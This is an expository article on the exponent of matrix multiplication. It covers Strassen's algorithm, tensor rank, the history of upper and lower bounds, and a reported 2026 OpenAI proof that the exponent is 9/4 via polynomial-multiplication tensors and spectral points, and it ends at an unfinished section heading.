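# The End of the Conjecture That Matrix Multiplication Has Exponent Two

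## The matrix multiplication exponent and the conjecture that it is two

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, measures how fast the work of multiplying matrices grows with their size. The best possible method multiplies two n × n matrices in roughly n^ω arithmetic operations. ω is 9/4, although for decades most researchers expected it to be 2. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proved this by releasing an algorithm with exponent 9/4 on 6 October 2026 and a proof that no algorithm has a smaller exponent on 24 November. The result holds over every field, as Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). A field is a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, such as the rational or the real numbers. OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer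 checks every step. An independent rebuild of that version, described in Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), passed two proof checkers by 5 December.

Formally, ω is the smallest number such that, for every ε > 0, some algorithm multiplies two n × n matrices with O(n^(ω+ε)) operations, which means at most a fixed constant times n^(ω+ε). Constant and logarithmic factors therefore do not affect ω.

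An algorithm here means an arithmetic circuit, a computation in which each step applies one field operation to two quantities, each an input, a constant or an earlier result. The size of the circuit is its number of steps. Computing ac + ad + bc + bd term by term takes four multiplications and three additions, so the circuit has size 7. Computing it as (a + b)(c + d) takes two additions and one multiplication, which reduces the size to 3. Fast matrix multiplication consists of finding savings of this kind that are much less obvious.

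Henry Cohn and Chris Umans recalled in *A group-theoretic approach to fast matrix multiplication* (2003) that computing determinants, inverting matrices and solving systems of linear equations all have the same exponent ω as matrix multiplication.

### Eight products or seven

The schoolbook rule for multiplying two n × n matrices A and B gives the entry in row i and column k of AB as aᵢ₁b₁ₖ + aᵢ₂b₂ₖ + … + aᵢₙbₙₖ. Each entry takes n multiplications and n − 1 additions, and the product has n² entries, so the method uses n³ multiplications and n³ − n² additions. *Group-theoretic Methods for Bounding the Exponent of Matrix Multiplication* (2007) gives the same total of 2n³ − n² operations. Doubling n multiplies this total by about eight, or 2³, so the exponent of the method is 3.

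In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that 2 × 2 matrices need eight multiplications, as Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* tells the story. He found a way to do it with seven. These are the products:

- M₁ = (A₁₁ + A₂₂)(B₁₁ + B₂₂)
- M₂ = (A₂₁ + A₂₂)B₁₁
- M₃ = A₁₁(B₁₂ − B₂₂)
- M₄ = A₂₂(B₂₁ − B₁₁)
- M₅ = (A₁₁ + A₁₂)B₂₂
- M₆ = (A₂₁ − A₁₁)(B₁₁ + B₁₂)
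- M₇ = (A₁₂ − A₂₂)(B₂₁ + B₂₂)

The four entries of the product are then M₁ + M₄ − M₅ + M₇ (top left), M₃ + M₅ (top right), M₂ + M₄ (bottom left) and M₁ − M₂ + M₃ + M₆ (bottom right). The top right entry is the quickest to check, since M₃ + M₅ = A₁₁B₁₂ − A₁₁B₂₂ + A₁₁B₂₂ + A₁₂B₂₂ = A₁₁B₁₂ + A₁₂B₂₂, which matches the definition of the matrix product.

Strassen's method uses one fewer multiplication than the schoolbook method but 18 additions and subtractions instead of four, so its advantage comes from applying it recursively to larger matrices. In each of the seven products, the factor from A is on the left and the factor from B is on the right, so the identities still hold when the entries are themselves matrices, for which the order of multiplication matters. One can therefore split each n × n matrix into four blocks of side n/2, apply the seven formulas to the blocks, and repeat this for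 each of the seven smaller products until the blocks are single numbers. If n = 2^k, this takes k rounds of splitting and 7^k multiplications of numbers. Since 7^k = n^(log₂ 7), the method's exponent is log₂ 7 ≈ 2.807.

Adding two blocks takes one operation per entry, so the 18 block additions in the first round take 18(n/2)² operations. Each further round has seven times as many blocks with a quarter of the entries, which multiplies the number of operations spent on additions by 7/4. These numbers form a geometric series dominated by the last round, and the total, including multiplications, is 7n^(log₂ 7) − 6n². The additions therefore change the constant but not the exponent. The constant still matters in practice: if the recursion runs all the way down, Strassen's method uses more operations than the schoolbook method at n = 512 and about 8 per cent fewer at n = 1024.

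The trick also works for matrices of other sizes. Any method that multiplies m × m matrices with r multiplications, again without swapping factors, gives ω ≤ log r / log m by the same recursion.

The lower bound ω ≥ 2 is easy to prove. The product has n² entries, all different expressions in the inputs, and each step of a circuit computes only one expression, so any circuit needs at least n² steps. The conjecture was that ω = 2.

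### Tensors and their ranks

Almost all work on ω since the late 1970s uses tensors, and so does the proof that ω = 9/4. Here a tensor is a three-dimensional array of numbers, and its three directions are called legs. The matrix multiplication tensor ⟨n,m,p⟩ encodes the product of an n × m matrix and an m × p matrix. Its three legs list the entries of the first matrix, the second matrix and their product. Each cell corresponds to two input entries and one output entry, and it holds a 1 if the product of those inputs is a term in that output and a 0 otherwise. For example, ⟨1,1,2⟩ encodes the product of a number and a row of two numbers, and is a 1 × 2 × 2 array with two 1s. The tensor ⟨2,2,2⟩ is a 4 × 4 × 4 array with eight 1s, one for each multiplication in the schoolbook method.

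Tensor rank is the least number of multiplications needed to compute all the outputs, where each multiplication is of a linear combination of the first inputs by a linear combination of the second, and each output is a linear combination of the resulting products. For example, the product of two linear polynomials, (a₀ + a₁t)(b₀ + b₁t), has coefficients a₀b₀, a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ and a₁b₁. Computing these directly takes four multiplications, but three are enough, because the middle coefficient is (a₀ + a₁)(b₀ + b₁) minus the other two. The rank is exactly 3, since linear combinations of two products cannot give three linearly independent outputs.

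A tensor S is a restriction of a tensor T if applying linear maps to the three legs of T gives S. Anyone who can solve T can then solve S with no further multiplications between inputs. For example, ⟨2,2,2⟩ is a restriction of ⟨3,3,3⟩, because 2×2 matrices can be multiplied as 3×3 matrices whose last row and column are zero. The unit tensor ⟨r⟩ stands for r separate multiplications of one number by another. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) defines the rank of T as the smallest r for which T is a restriction of ⟨r⟩. In these terms, Strassen discovered in 1969 that ⟨2,2,2⟩ is a restriction of ⟨7⟩.

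Degeneration is the approximate version. The linear maps may now contain a parameter that goes to zero, and T need only turn into S in the limit. Border rank is what rank becomes with degeneration in place of restriction. Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, works through an example that goes back to Strassen. Suppose one wants the three numbers

x₀y₁ + x₁y₀, x₀y₂ + x₂y₀ and x₀y₃ + x₃y₀.

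Term by term that is six multiplications. Instead pick a small number λ and multiply out

(x₀ + λx₁)(y₀ + λy₁) = x₀y₀ + λ(x₀y₁ + x₁y₀) + λ²x₁y₁.

Subtracting x₀y₀ and dividing by λ leaves the first number on the list plus an error λx₁y₁, which vanishes as λ goes to zero. The other two numbers can be computed the same way, reusing x₀y₀, so four multiplications are enough instead of six. For q numbers, q + 1 multiplications suffice.

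An algorithm that is right only in a limit can still be used for exact arithmetic. One treats λ as a formal symbol, computes with polynomials in λ, and reads off the wanted coefficient exactly. This requires extra arithmetic, but when one applies the scheme recursively N times, the degree of those polynomials grows only in proportion to N. The extra factor is therefore a polynomial in N, while the number of multiplications grows like r^N, so the exponent is the same whether one uses rank or border rank.

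The direct sum S ⊕ T of two tensors represents two problems with no variables in common. For example, ⟨2,2,2⟩ ⊕ ⟨2,2,2⟩ represents two unrelated products of 2 × 2 matrices, which together take at most 7 + 7 = 14 multiplications. The tensor product S ⊗ T nests one problem inside the other, as block matrices do, so ⟨2,2,2⟩ ⊗ ⟨2,2,2⟩ is ⟨4,4,4⟩, and its rank is at most 7 × 7 = 49.

The rank of a tensor product can be smaller than the product of the ranks, since an algorithm for the large problem may exploit structure that the small ones lack. Asymptotic rank accounts for all such savings. For a tensor T, it is the limit, as N grows, of the Nth root of the rank of the Nth tensor power of T. The tensor of the three numbers above has asymptotic rank exactly 4, since its border rank gives an upper bound of 4 and its four independent variables x₀, …, x₃ give a matching lower bound. For matrix multiplication,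 as Li notes, ω is the base-2 logarithm of the asymptotic rank of ⟨2,2,2⟩. Strassen's algorithm shows that this asymptotic rank is at most 7. The conjecture was that it equals 4, but the true value is 2^(9/4), about 4.757.

### Schönhage's inequality and the records

A restriction on all this hampered the search in the 1970s: one had to find a cheap way of doing a single matrix product. In 1981 Arnold Schönhage removed it. His asymptotic sum inequality concerns a direct sum of matrix products of possibly different shapes, ⟨E₁,H₁,L₁⟩ ⊕ … ⊕ ⟨E_q,H_q,L_q⟩. If this direct sum has border rank at most r, then

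(E₁H₁L₁)^(ω/3) + … + (E_qH_qL_q)^(ω/3) ≤ r.

An algorithm for several independent matrix products gives a bound on ω because those products can serve as the block multiplications in one larger product. Suppose first that all of them have the same square shape, so that r multiplications compute K independent products of m × m matrices. Choose s so that K is about s^ω. A good algorithm for s × s matrices needs about K multiplications, and if its entries are m × m blocks, the K independent products supply these multiplications. So r multiplications suffice for matrices of side sm, which gives (sm)^ω ≤ r, or K·m^ω ≤ r, up to small losses. For mixed shapes, one takes a high tensor power of the whole direct sum, expands it like a binomial, and keeps the shape that contributes the most. The cube root in the formula comes from combining the three rotations of a product of shape E × H × L into a square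 product of side EHL, with the number of multiplications cubed.

Schönhage found that computing unrelated products together can save a great deal, which is what makes the inequality useful. A column of length n times a row of length m has nm outputs and border rank nm. An inner product of two vectors of length (n − 1)(m − 1) takes (n − 1)(m − 1) multiplications alone. The border rank of the two together is nm + 1. For n = m = 4, this is 17 instead of the expected 16 + 9 = 25. The inequality then becomes 16^(ω/3) + 9^(ω/3) ≤ 17, which fails already at ω = 2.55, so ω < 2.55. *Tensor Rank and Complexity* (2020) gives this figure for Schönhage's advance, though his published record was lower, at 2.522.

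From 1986 on, the records came from the laser method, Strassen's technique for extracting large independent matrix products from high powers of a tensor of low border rank. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd supplied the tensor that nearly everyone used afterwards. The table's older entries come from the list in *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026). The last entry before OpenAI's comes from *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026), and the one before that from Josh Alman and colleagues.

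| Year | Who | Upper bound on ω |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.807355 |
| 1981 | Schönhage | 2.522 |
| 1986 | Strassen | 2.479 |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.375477 |
| 2024 | Alman and colleagues | 2.371339 |
| August 2026 | Dupont and colleagues | 2.371177 |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | 2.25 |

The bound fell by 0.43 between 1969 and 1990, and by 0.0043, a hundredth as much, in the next 36 years. In Quanta Magazine's *New breakthrough brings matrix multiplication closer to ideal* (2024), the computer scientist William Kuszmaul described a gain of about 0.001 as the biggest improvement in more than a decade.

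Improving the last digits took a lot of effort. Each bound requires solving an optimisation problem, and when Dupont and colleagues went from three levels of recursion to four, the number of adjustable parameters rose from about 25,000 to 7 million. Their optimisation method lowered the exponent by roughly 0.0001. They then used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite and test code, to improve the method, which brought the total reduction to 0.00016. Zadeh lowered the bound further, to 2.37115924, in a paper dated 6 October 2026, the day OpenAI released its algorithm with exponent 9/4.

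### Lower bounds that never moved the exponent

The lower bounds on how many multiplications any algorithm must use look surprisingly weak by comparison. Until November 2026, every one of them was a constant times n².

Strassen proved a lower bound of 3n²/2 on the border rank of matrix multiplication, and Thomas Lickteig added a term of about n/2. The bound for large matrices then did not improve for nearly thirty years. Landsberg and Ottaviani (2011), in *New lower bounds for the border rank of matrix multiplication*, raised it to 2n² − n by finding new equations that every tensor of low border rank must satisfy and matrix multiplication does not. Landsberg and Michałek (2016), in *A 2n^2-log(n)-1 lower bound for the border rank of matrix multiplication*, raised it to 2n² − ⌈log₂ n⌉ − 1. For matrices of side 1000, this increased the bound from 1,999,000 to 1,999,989.

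Rank is never smaller than border rank, and the known lower bounds for it were somewhat better. Markus Bläser proved a lower bound of 2.5n² − 3n in 1999. Landsberg improved on this for all n above 84 in *New lower bounds for the rank of matrix multiplication* (2012), and by 2017 the best lower bound had a leading term of 3n², according to *Inner Rank and Lower Bounds for Matrix Multiplication* (2017).

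None of this affected ω, because a lower bound can raise the exponent only if it outgrows every multiple of n². A bound of 3n² rules out an algorithm with 2.9n² multiplications but not one with 4n², and both have exponent 2. If we write 3n² as n^(2+δ), then δ = log 3 / log n, which is about 0.08 at n = 1,000,000 and goes to zero as n grows.

An upper bound on ω can also come from a single matrix size, while a lower bound has to deal with all sizes at once, and this explains a good deal of the history. Strassen got an upper bound from one identity for 2 × 2 matrices because the identity can be applied recursively to the blocks of larger matrices. Impossibility proofs don't extend to larger sizes in this way. The border rank of ⟨2,2,2⟩ is exactly 7, so 2 × 2 matrices can't be multiplied with six products, but it doesn't follow that ⟨4,4,4⟩ needs 49. If ranks always multiplied like this, ω would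 be log₂ 7 and the later records could not exist.

The standard tools could not do that even in principle. Most of them are rank methods, which rearrange the three-dimensional array into an ordinary matrix by a fixed linear rule, chosen so that a tensor of rank one always becomes a matrix of rank at most c. If a tensor becomes a matrix of rank R, it must be a sum of at least R/c rank-one tensors. These methods are attractive because the rank of a matrix is easy to compute. But Klim Efremenko and colleagues proved in *Barriers for Rank Methods in Arithmetic Complexity* (2017) that no such rule can prove a lower bound above 8N on the rank of a three-dimensional tensor of side N. The tensor ⟨n,n,n⟩ has side n², so rank methods cannot prove a bound above 8n². The substitution method, which sets variables to zero one at a time and counts the products that disappear, could give at most 3n² − 3.

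In 2016, Landsberg and Michałek saw no viable proposal for proving that the exponent is below 2.3, and no existing technique that could prove even a lower bound of 2n² on the border rank.

### Why people believed in two

The known bounds left ω between 2 and about 2.37, and the field conjectured that it was 2. The conjecture has no single author. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, two of the leading record-holders, wrote in *Limits on All Known (and Some Unknown) Approaches to Matrix Multiplication* (2018) only that many people had conjectured ω = 2 over the years. Cohn and Umans called it widely believed in 2003, and *Tensor Rank and Complexity* (2020) stated it as a numbered conjecture and also said that experts widely believed it. *Asymptotic tensor rank is characterized by polynomials* (2024) was more cautious, calling ω = 2 "very well possible". Strassen, who started the subject,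 apparently did not believe it. Vassilevska Williams told Quanta Magazine that when she asked him whether exponent 2 was attainable, he answered "no, no, no, no, no".

What did the believers have to go on?

The falling records were the most visible evidence for the conjecture, but they deserve less weight than they got. A new record proves that the previous method was not optimal, but gives no information about where the sequence ends. Extrapolating records is a bad way to find a constant, and the curve since 1990 flattens out near 2.37, which supports neither 2 nor 2.25. The early drop from 3 to 2.38 within about two decades did show that intuition about matrix multiplication was unreliable, and people who had seen the "obvious" exponent 3 proved wrong were understandably reluctant to trust any other value above 2.

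A better argument was that several conjectures, each natural in its own setting, would imply ω = 2. One is Strassen's asymptotic rank conjecture, a general statement about the asymptotic rank of tensors. Cohn, Umans and two colleagues stated two more in *Group-theoretic algorithms for matrix multiplication* (2005), about structures in finite groups and a related combinatorial question. Cohn and Umans added another in *Fast matrix multiplication using coherent configurations* (2012). These were not four independent pieces of evidence. The 2012 conjecture follows from either of the 2005 ones, so it is weaker, and Cohn and Umans recommended it as the easiest route for that reason. More importantly, a conjecture that implies ω = 2 is evidence for ω = 2 only to the extent that there are other reasons to believe the conjecture, and here there were few. There was even some evidence against conjectures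 of this family, because Noga Alon, Amir Shpilka and Umans had shown that two of them contradict a well-known conjecture of Erdős and Rado about large families of sets. *Limits on All Known (and Some Unknown) Approaches to Matrix Multiplication* calls the Erdős–Rado conjecture widely believed, while Cohn and Umans saw no strong consensus for the version at issue.

"I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful," Umans told Quanta Magazine in 2021, after admitting that scientific thinking and wishful thinking are hard to tell apart here. Alman and Vassilevska Williams called the conjecture extremely attractive because it would immediately give nearly optimal algorithms for many other problems. Both are reasons to want ω = 2 rather than evidence for it. An argument from elegance that might count as evidence is that a basic constant of mathematics is more likely to be a simple number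 than something like 2.3712, and 2 was the only simple candidate known. The first premise held up rather well, since the exponent turned out to be a rational number with denominator 4, but the second was wrong.

The remaining argument for the conjecture was that nobody had found an obstruction. By 2018 there were theorems showing that particular methods cannot reach 2, but no known result ruled out an exponent of 2. The lack of a known obstruction is not evidence either way, because the available tools would not have revealed one if it existed. Rank methods cannot prove a lower bound above 8n² whatever the value of ω, so they would have given the same bounds whether ω was 2 or 2.37.

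That leaves rather little evidence for ω = 2, as Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist who writes a widely read blog, had said for years. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), posted on 25 November 2026, the day after the lower bound appeared, he recalls that he often heard colleagues express "extreme confidence" in ω = 2 and that he always objected. He had no strong argument for ω > 2, but he saw none for ω = 2 either. His assessment seems right. In 2025, the literature supported calling the question open, with perhaps a mild lean one way or the other. It gave no basis for extreme confidence, and this would be true even if ω had turned out to be 2.

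Like everyone else, Aaronson was surprised to see a proof that ω is greater than 2. He could imagine that it was true, but he never thought proving it would be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the statement that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. Both proofs require an argument that covers all possible algorithms, including those nobody has thought of, and for matrix multiplication the existing techniques had not produced any bound that grows faster than a constant times the length of the input. The bounds themselves differ greatly in size. Two n × n matrices contain N = 2n² numbers, so n^(9/4) operations are about N^(9/8), barely more than the length of the input, whereas P ≠ NP requires a bound that exceeds every power of N. OpenAI released its lower bound seven weeks after the algorithm that matches it.

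## How polynomial multiplication gives an algorithm with exponent 9/4

OpenAI proved that ω is at most 9/4 in the last of three preprints on the exponent. According to Li, the first lowered the old record only slightly, using a more intricate version of the laser method. The second, dated 24 September 2026, introduced a new technique and reached ω < 2.258. The third, dated 2 October, applied essentially the same technique to a different family of tensors and reached 9/4.

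Those tensors encode the multiplication of polynomials, which is much easier than multiplying matrices. The general strategy, which Schönhage and Strassen had already used, is to take many copies of an easy problem, rearrange them into matrix products, and compare the amount of matrix multiplication this yields with the computation the copies require. OpenAI's proof wastes less in the rearranging and starts from a problem better suited to the new method. Amanov and colleagues split the proof into five ingredients, each with a proof of about a page.

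### Polynomials are cheap to multiply

A polynomial has length a if it has a coefficients, so its degree is at most a − 1. The polynomial multiplication tensor P(a,b) encodes the product of a polynomial f of length a and a polynomial g of length b. It is an array of size a × b × (a + b − 1), with a 1 in cell (i, j, k) if k = i + j − 1 and a 0 otherwise, because multiplying powers of t adds their exponents. For example, P(2,2) encodes the product of two linear polynomials, which takes three multiplications instead of four.

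The saving for longer polynomials comes from interpolation. The product fg has a + b − 1 coefficients, so its values at a + b − 1 different points determine it. One evaluates f and g at these points, multiplies the two values at each point, and recovers the coefficients of fg from the results. Evaluation and recovery are linear, so only the a + b − 1 multiplications of values count towards the rank. Multiplying two polynomials of length 100 this way takes 199 multiplications, compared with 10,000 term by term. A small finite field may not have enough points, but one can then use points that involve a formal parameter, and the border rank of P(a,b) is still at most a + b − 1.

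Polynomial and matrix multiplication coincide when one of the polynomials has length 1, so that it is a single number. P(1,b) multiplies a number by a list of b numbers, which is the matrix product ⟨1,1,b⟩. Similarly, P(a,1) is ⟨a,1,1⟩, and exchanging its second and third legs gives ⟨1,a,1⟩, the inner product of two vectors of length a. Every matrix product can be built from these thin ones, because ⟨k,l,m⟩ is the tensor product of ⟨k,1,1⟩, ⟨1,l,1⟩ and ⟨1,1,m⟩. The plan is to start with long polynomials, where interpolation saves many multiplications, and cut them down to length 1 while losing as little of that saving as possible.

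### Products that share a factor

Cutting up g while keeping f whole produces several smaller problems that all involve the same f. This situation is described by a partial direct sum, written T₁ ⊕₁ T₂, in which the two tensors share their first leg but have independent second and third legs. For example, P(a,b) ⊕₁ P(a,b) encodes computing fg and fh for one f and two unrelated polynomials g and h. The partial direct sum of k copies of a tensor T is T ⊗ ⟨1,1,k⟩.

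Schönhage's inequality does not apply here because it holds only for direct sums, in which the problems share no variables. We need another way to determine how much matrix multiplication a partial direct sum yields.

The difficulty shows up in a tensor from the previous section, the three numbers x₀y₁ + x₁y₀, x₀y₂ + x₂y₀ and x₀y₃ + x₃y₀, which take four multiplications in the limit. This is the case q = 3 of a tensor that Strassen used in the 1980s. It is a partial direct sum of two matrix products, x₀ times the y's and y₀ times the x's, which share the leg of the three outputs. Its tensor square contains two products of a column of length 3 by a row of length 3, and both add their results into the same 3 × 3 table, but one of them does so in transposed form. If both had the same orientation, together they would be the product of a 3 × 2 and a 2 × 3 matrix. Coppersmith and Winograd called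 the indices of such a table "schizophrenic", since each is a row index for one product and a column index for the other. Strassen's laser method avoids the conflict by keeping only pieces that have no variables in common, which loses part of the value of the tensor.

OpenAI's separation step resolves the conflict. Write T ⊵ S when S is a degeneration of T. Suppose that T₁, …, T_m share their first leg, and take the tensor product of their partial direct sum with P(m,t). This provides m copies of the shared leg, numbered i, along with t copies of every second leg, numbered j, and m + t − 1 copies of every third leg, numbered k, where k = i + j − 1 in every term. The aim is for each tensor T_ℓ to use only copy ℓ of the shared leg, because then no two of the tensors have a variable in common. To get there, multiply

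- copy i of the shared leg by λ to the power i²,
- copy j of the second leg of T_ℓ by λ to the power ℓ² + 2ℓ(j − 1),
- copy k of the third leg of T_ℓ by λ to the power −2ℓk.

Since k = i + j − 1, the three exponents add up to (i − ℓ)². As λ goes to zero, the terms with i = ℓ stay as they are and all others vanish. In symbols,

(T₁ ⊕₁ … ⊕₁ T_m) ⊗ P(m,t) ⊵ (T₁ ⊕ … ⊕ T_m) ⊗ P(1,t).

Let m = t = r, and let all r tensors be isomorphic to one tensor S, with any twist in how they use the shared leg. Since P(r,r) takes 2r − 1 multiplications, 2r − 1 runs of the partial direct sum yield r separate copies of S ⊗ ⟨1,1,r⟩. That is slightly more than half a copy per run, and a factor of one half does not affect the exponent once one passes to high tensor powers. Without twists, r copies of S that share a leg are exactly S ⊗ ⟨1,1,r⟩, so the twists make no difference beyond this factor. Li calls this result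 the untwisting lemma and considers it the central part of OpenAI's work.

The lemma gives ω < 2.3212 when applied to Strassen's tensor. The 2N-th tensor power of the three-number problem contains about 4^N matrix products, all sharing one leg, and each has volume 3^(2N), where volume means the product of the three dimensions. The lemma merges them into a single matrix product of volume about 6^(2N). This product has border rank at most 4^(2N), so Schönhage's inequality gives 6^(ω/3) ≤ 4, which implies the bound. The laser method gets 2.48 at best from the same family of tensors. The new bound uses one new lemma and a tensor of border rank 4 that was available in the 1980s, and it is lower than every record that came from the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor between 1990 and August 2026.

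### Cutting the polynomials

Two more degenerations turn long polynomials into short ones, and neither of them touches f.

The concavity degeneration trades two products of equal length for one longer and one shorter product:

P(a,b) ⊕₁ P(a,b) ⊵ P(a,b+1) ⊕₁ P(a,b−1), for b ≥ 2.

Suppose one can compute fg and fh for any polynomials g and h of length b. This also gives the product of f with the polynomial g + th, which has length b + 1, because f(g + th) = fg + t·fh. Some information is left over, because different pairs (g, h) can give the same g + th. The polynomial g + th is zero exactly when (g, h) = (−tp, p) for some p of length b − 1, and the two known products are then −t·fp and fp. The leftover part therefore computes the shorter product fp. The two parts are not quite independent, but only one interferes with the other, and multiplying the parts by suitable powers of λ removes the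 interference in the limit.

For the tripling degeneration, write P′(a,b) for P(a,b) with its second and third legs exchanged. Then

P(a,3b+a−1) ⊵ P(a,b) ⊕₁ P′(a,b) ⊕₁ P(a,b).

The smallest case, a = 2 and b = 1, contains the whole idea. Multiply f₀ + f₁t by g₀ + g₁t + g₂t² + g₃t³. The five coefficients of the product are

f₀g₀, f₁g₀ + f₀g₁, f₁g₁ + f₀g₂, f₁g₂ + f₀g₃ and f₁g₃.

If the terms f₀g₁ and f₁g₂ were missing, the first two coefficients would be f times the number g₀, and the last two would be f times the number g₃. The middle coefficient is already an inner product of length 2. Replacing g₁ and g₂ by λg₁ and λg₂, and dividing the middle coefficient by λ, leaves the middle coefficient unchanged but multiplies the two unwanted terms by λ. These terms vanish as λ tends to 0, so in the limit five multiplications give products that would otherwise take six.

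For general a and b, the lowest b and the highest b coefficients of g form two separate polynomials. Their products with f fill the first and the last a + b − 1 coefficients of fg, leaving b coefficients free between them. To keep the two products from overlapping, g needs a gap of at least a − 1 coefficients between the two polynomials. A simpler construction would leave this gap empty, but the tripling degeneration widens it by b coefficients and fits a third product into it. The third product has its legs exchanged, but this matters little because one eventually uses all six orderings of the legs.

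### Two examples small enough to do by hand

These tools lead to a simple rule for bounding ω. Suppose that r multiplications are enough to turn a matrix product of volume n into a partial direct sum of thin matrix products whose volumes add up to cn. Then c^(ω/3) ≤ r, or

ω ≤ 3 log r / log c.

To prove this, Amanov and colleagues take the tensor product of the six versions of the problem obtained by permuting its legs, which makes every matrix product in it square. The separation step then merges the thin pieces in high tensor powers. The original matrix product of volume n is now a factor on both sides, as an input and as an output, so it cancels.

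For the first example, start with four copies of P(2,2) that share f. The rearrangement takes three steps:

1. Apply the concavity degeneration to two pairs. Each pair becomes one P(2,1) and one P(2,3).
2. Apply it again to the two copies of P(2,3), which become P(2,2) and P(2,4).
3. Apply the tripling degeneration to P(2,4), which becomes two copies of P(2,1) and one P′(2,1).

The result consists of four copies of P(2,1), one P′(2,1) and one P(2,2). The first five are matrix products of volume 2 each. The P(2,2) goes into the next round, so each round uses up three copies of P(2,2) and produces a volume of 10. After k rounds, 3k + 1 copies have produced a volume of 10k, so c approaches 10/3. P(2,2) takes r = 3 multiplications, and the rule gives ω ≤ 3 log 3 / log(10/3) < 2.74.

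Starting from P(2,4), which takes five multiplications, gives a better bound. A single tripling step produces three pieces of volume 2, so c = 6 and ω ≤ 3 log 5 / log 6 < 2.695. Both bounds improve on Strassen's 2.807 from 1969, but neither comes near the 2.3212 above, because Strassen's tensor also gives a volume of 6 but takes four multiplications instead of five.

Polynomials give an advantage only when they are long. But with long polynomials, the degenerations can be applied in a great many orders, and one can also take tensor powers first, so finding the best combination by hand looks hopeless.

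### Spectral points

OpenAI's proof avoids the search by means of a theory that Strassen developed in the 1980s. A spectral point is a function φ that assigns a nonnegative number to every tensor and satisfies four conditions:

- φ(S ⊕ T) = φ(S) + φ(T),
- φ(S ⊗ T) = φ(S)φ(T),
- φ(S) ≤ φ(T) whenever S is a restriction of T,
- φ(⟨1⟩) = 1, where ⟨1⟩ is a single multiplication of two numbers.

It follows that φ(⟨r⟩) = r, where ⟨r⟩ stands for r separate multiplications, and that φ cannot increase under degeneration either. The simplest spectral points are the ranks of the ordinary matrices formed by merging two legs of the array. For ⟨2,2,2⟩ this rank is 4.

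Every spectral point φ gives a lower bound on rank, since φ(T) ≤ r for any tensor T of rank r. Conversely, Strassen's duality theorem shows that the spectral points together determine how fast the rank of a tensor's powers grows. A tensor S is an asymptotic restriction of T if high powers of S are restrictions of equally high powers of T, up to factors that do not affect the growth rate. By the theorem, S is an asymptotic restriction of T exactly when φ(S) ≤ φ(T) for every spectral point φ. In particular, ω is the largest value of log₂ φ(⟨2,2,2⟩) over all spectral points. To prove ω ≤ 9/4, it is therefore enough to show that φ(⟨2,2,2⟩) ≤ 2^(9/4) for every spectral point φ.

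The proof uses only the four conditions, so it doesn't need a complete list of the spectral points, which nobody has. For a fixed spectral point φ, we write φ(⟨1,1,2⟩) = 2^(p₁), φ(⟨2,1,1⟩) = 2^(p₂) and φ(⟨1,2,1⟩) = 2^(p₃). Each exponent is between 0 and 1, and φ(⟨2,2,2⟩) = 2^p with p = p₁ + p₂ + p₃. Each ingredient becomes an inequality. In the table, F(a,b) stands for φ(P(a,b))^(1/p₁) and F′(a,b) for φ(P′(a,b))^(1/p₁). The case p₁ = 0 needs a separate but trivial argument.

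| Ingredient | Inequality |
|---|---|
| Interpolation | φ(P(a,b)) ≤ a + b − 1 |
| Separation | φ(S ⊕₁ T)^(1/p₁) ≥ φ(S)^(1/p₁) + φ(T)^(1/p₁) |
| Concavity | F(a,b+1) + F(a,b−1) ≤ 2F(a,b) |
| Tripling | 2F(a,b) + F′(a,b) ≤ F(a,3b+a−1) |

The separation inequality takes the most work to prove. For isomorphic tensors, it follows from the count of 2r − 1 runs for r copies. For different tensors S and T, one expands a high tensor power of S ⊕₁ T like a binomial and groups together terms with the same number of S's and the same number of T's. The terms in each group are isomorphic. The last two inequalities then follow immediately from the degenerations.

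### Where the number 9/4 comes from

It remains to determine how fast F can grow. The argument is easiest to follow when permuting the legs does not change the values of the spectral point φ. In that case, F′ = F, the order of a and b does not matter, and p₁ = p/3.

The tripling inequality now reads F(a,3b+a−1) ≥ 3F(a,b). So when the second length grows from b to 3b + a − 1, which takes 2b + a − 1 steps of one, F increases by at least 2F(a,b). By concavity the increases get smaller from step to step, or at least no larger, so the first increase is at least the average one:

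F(a,b+1) ≥ F(a,b) · (1 + 2/(2b+a−1)).

When both lengths are about n, the factor is about 1 + 2/(3n). Lengthening the other polynomial by one multiplies F by about the same factor. Going from n to n + 1 in both lengths therefore multiplies F by about 1 + 4/(3n), so F grows like n^(4/3). Since F is φ(P(n,n)) raised to the power 3/p, φ(P(n,n)) is at least n^(4p/9). But by interpolation, φ(P(n,n)) is at most 2n − 1. For large n, both bounds can hold only if 4p/9 ≤ 1, which means p ≤ 9/4.

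A general spectral point need not be symmetric, so Amanov and colleagues multiply the values of φ for all six orderings of the legs of P(a,a). The same growth argument shows that this product is at least a^(8p/3), while interpolation limits each of the six factors to 2a − 1. Hence

a^(8p/3) ≤ (2a − 1)⁶ < 64a⁶

for every a. As a grows, the constant 64 ceases to matter, so 8p/3 ≤ 6 and p ≤ 9/4. Since this holds for every spectral point, ω ≤ 9/4.

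For a fixed length a, the argument gives a bound weaker than 9/4. The bound is 3 log 3 / log(10/3) at a = 2, as in the example above, and below 2.65 at a = 3. The bounds approach 9/4 slowly, and the explicit formula beats the August 2026 bound of 2.371177 only when the polynomials have length about 190 or more. The proof therefore needs long polynomials, whereas Strassen's tensor gives 2.3212 with q = 3.

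Amanov and colleagues also proved that no combination of these ingredients gives a bound below 9/4. Whether a new ingredient could give one remained open until OpenAI's lower bound settled the question in November.

### An explicit algorithm

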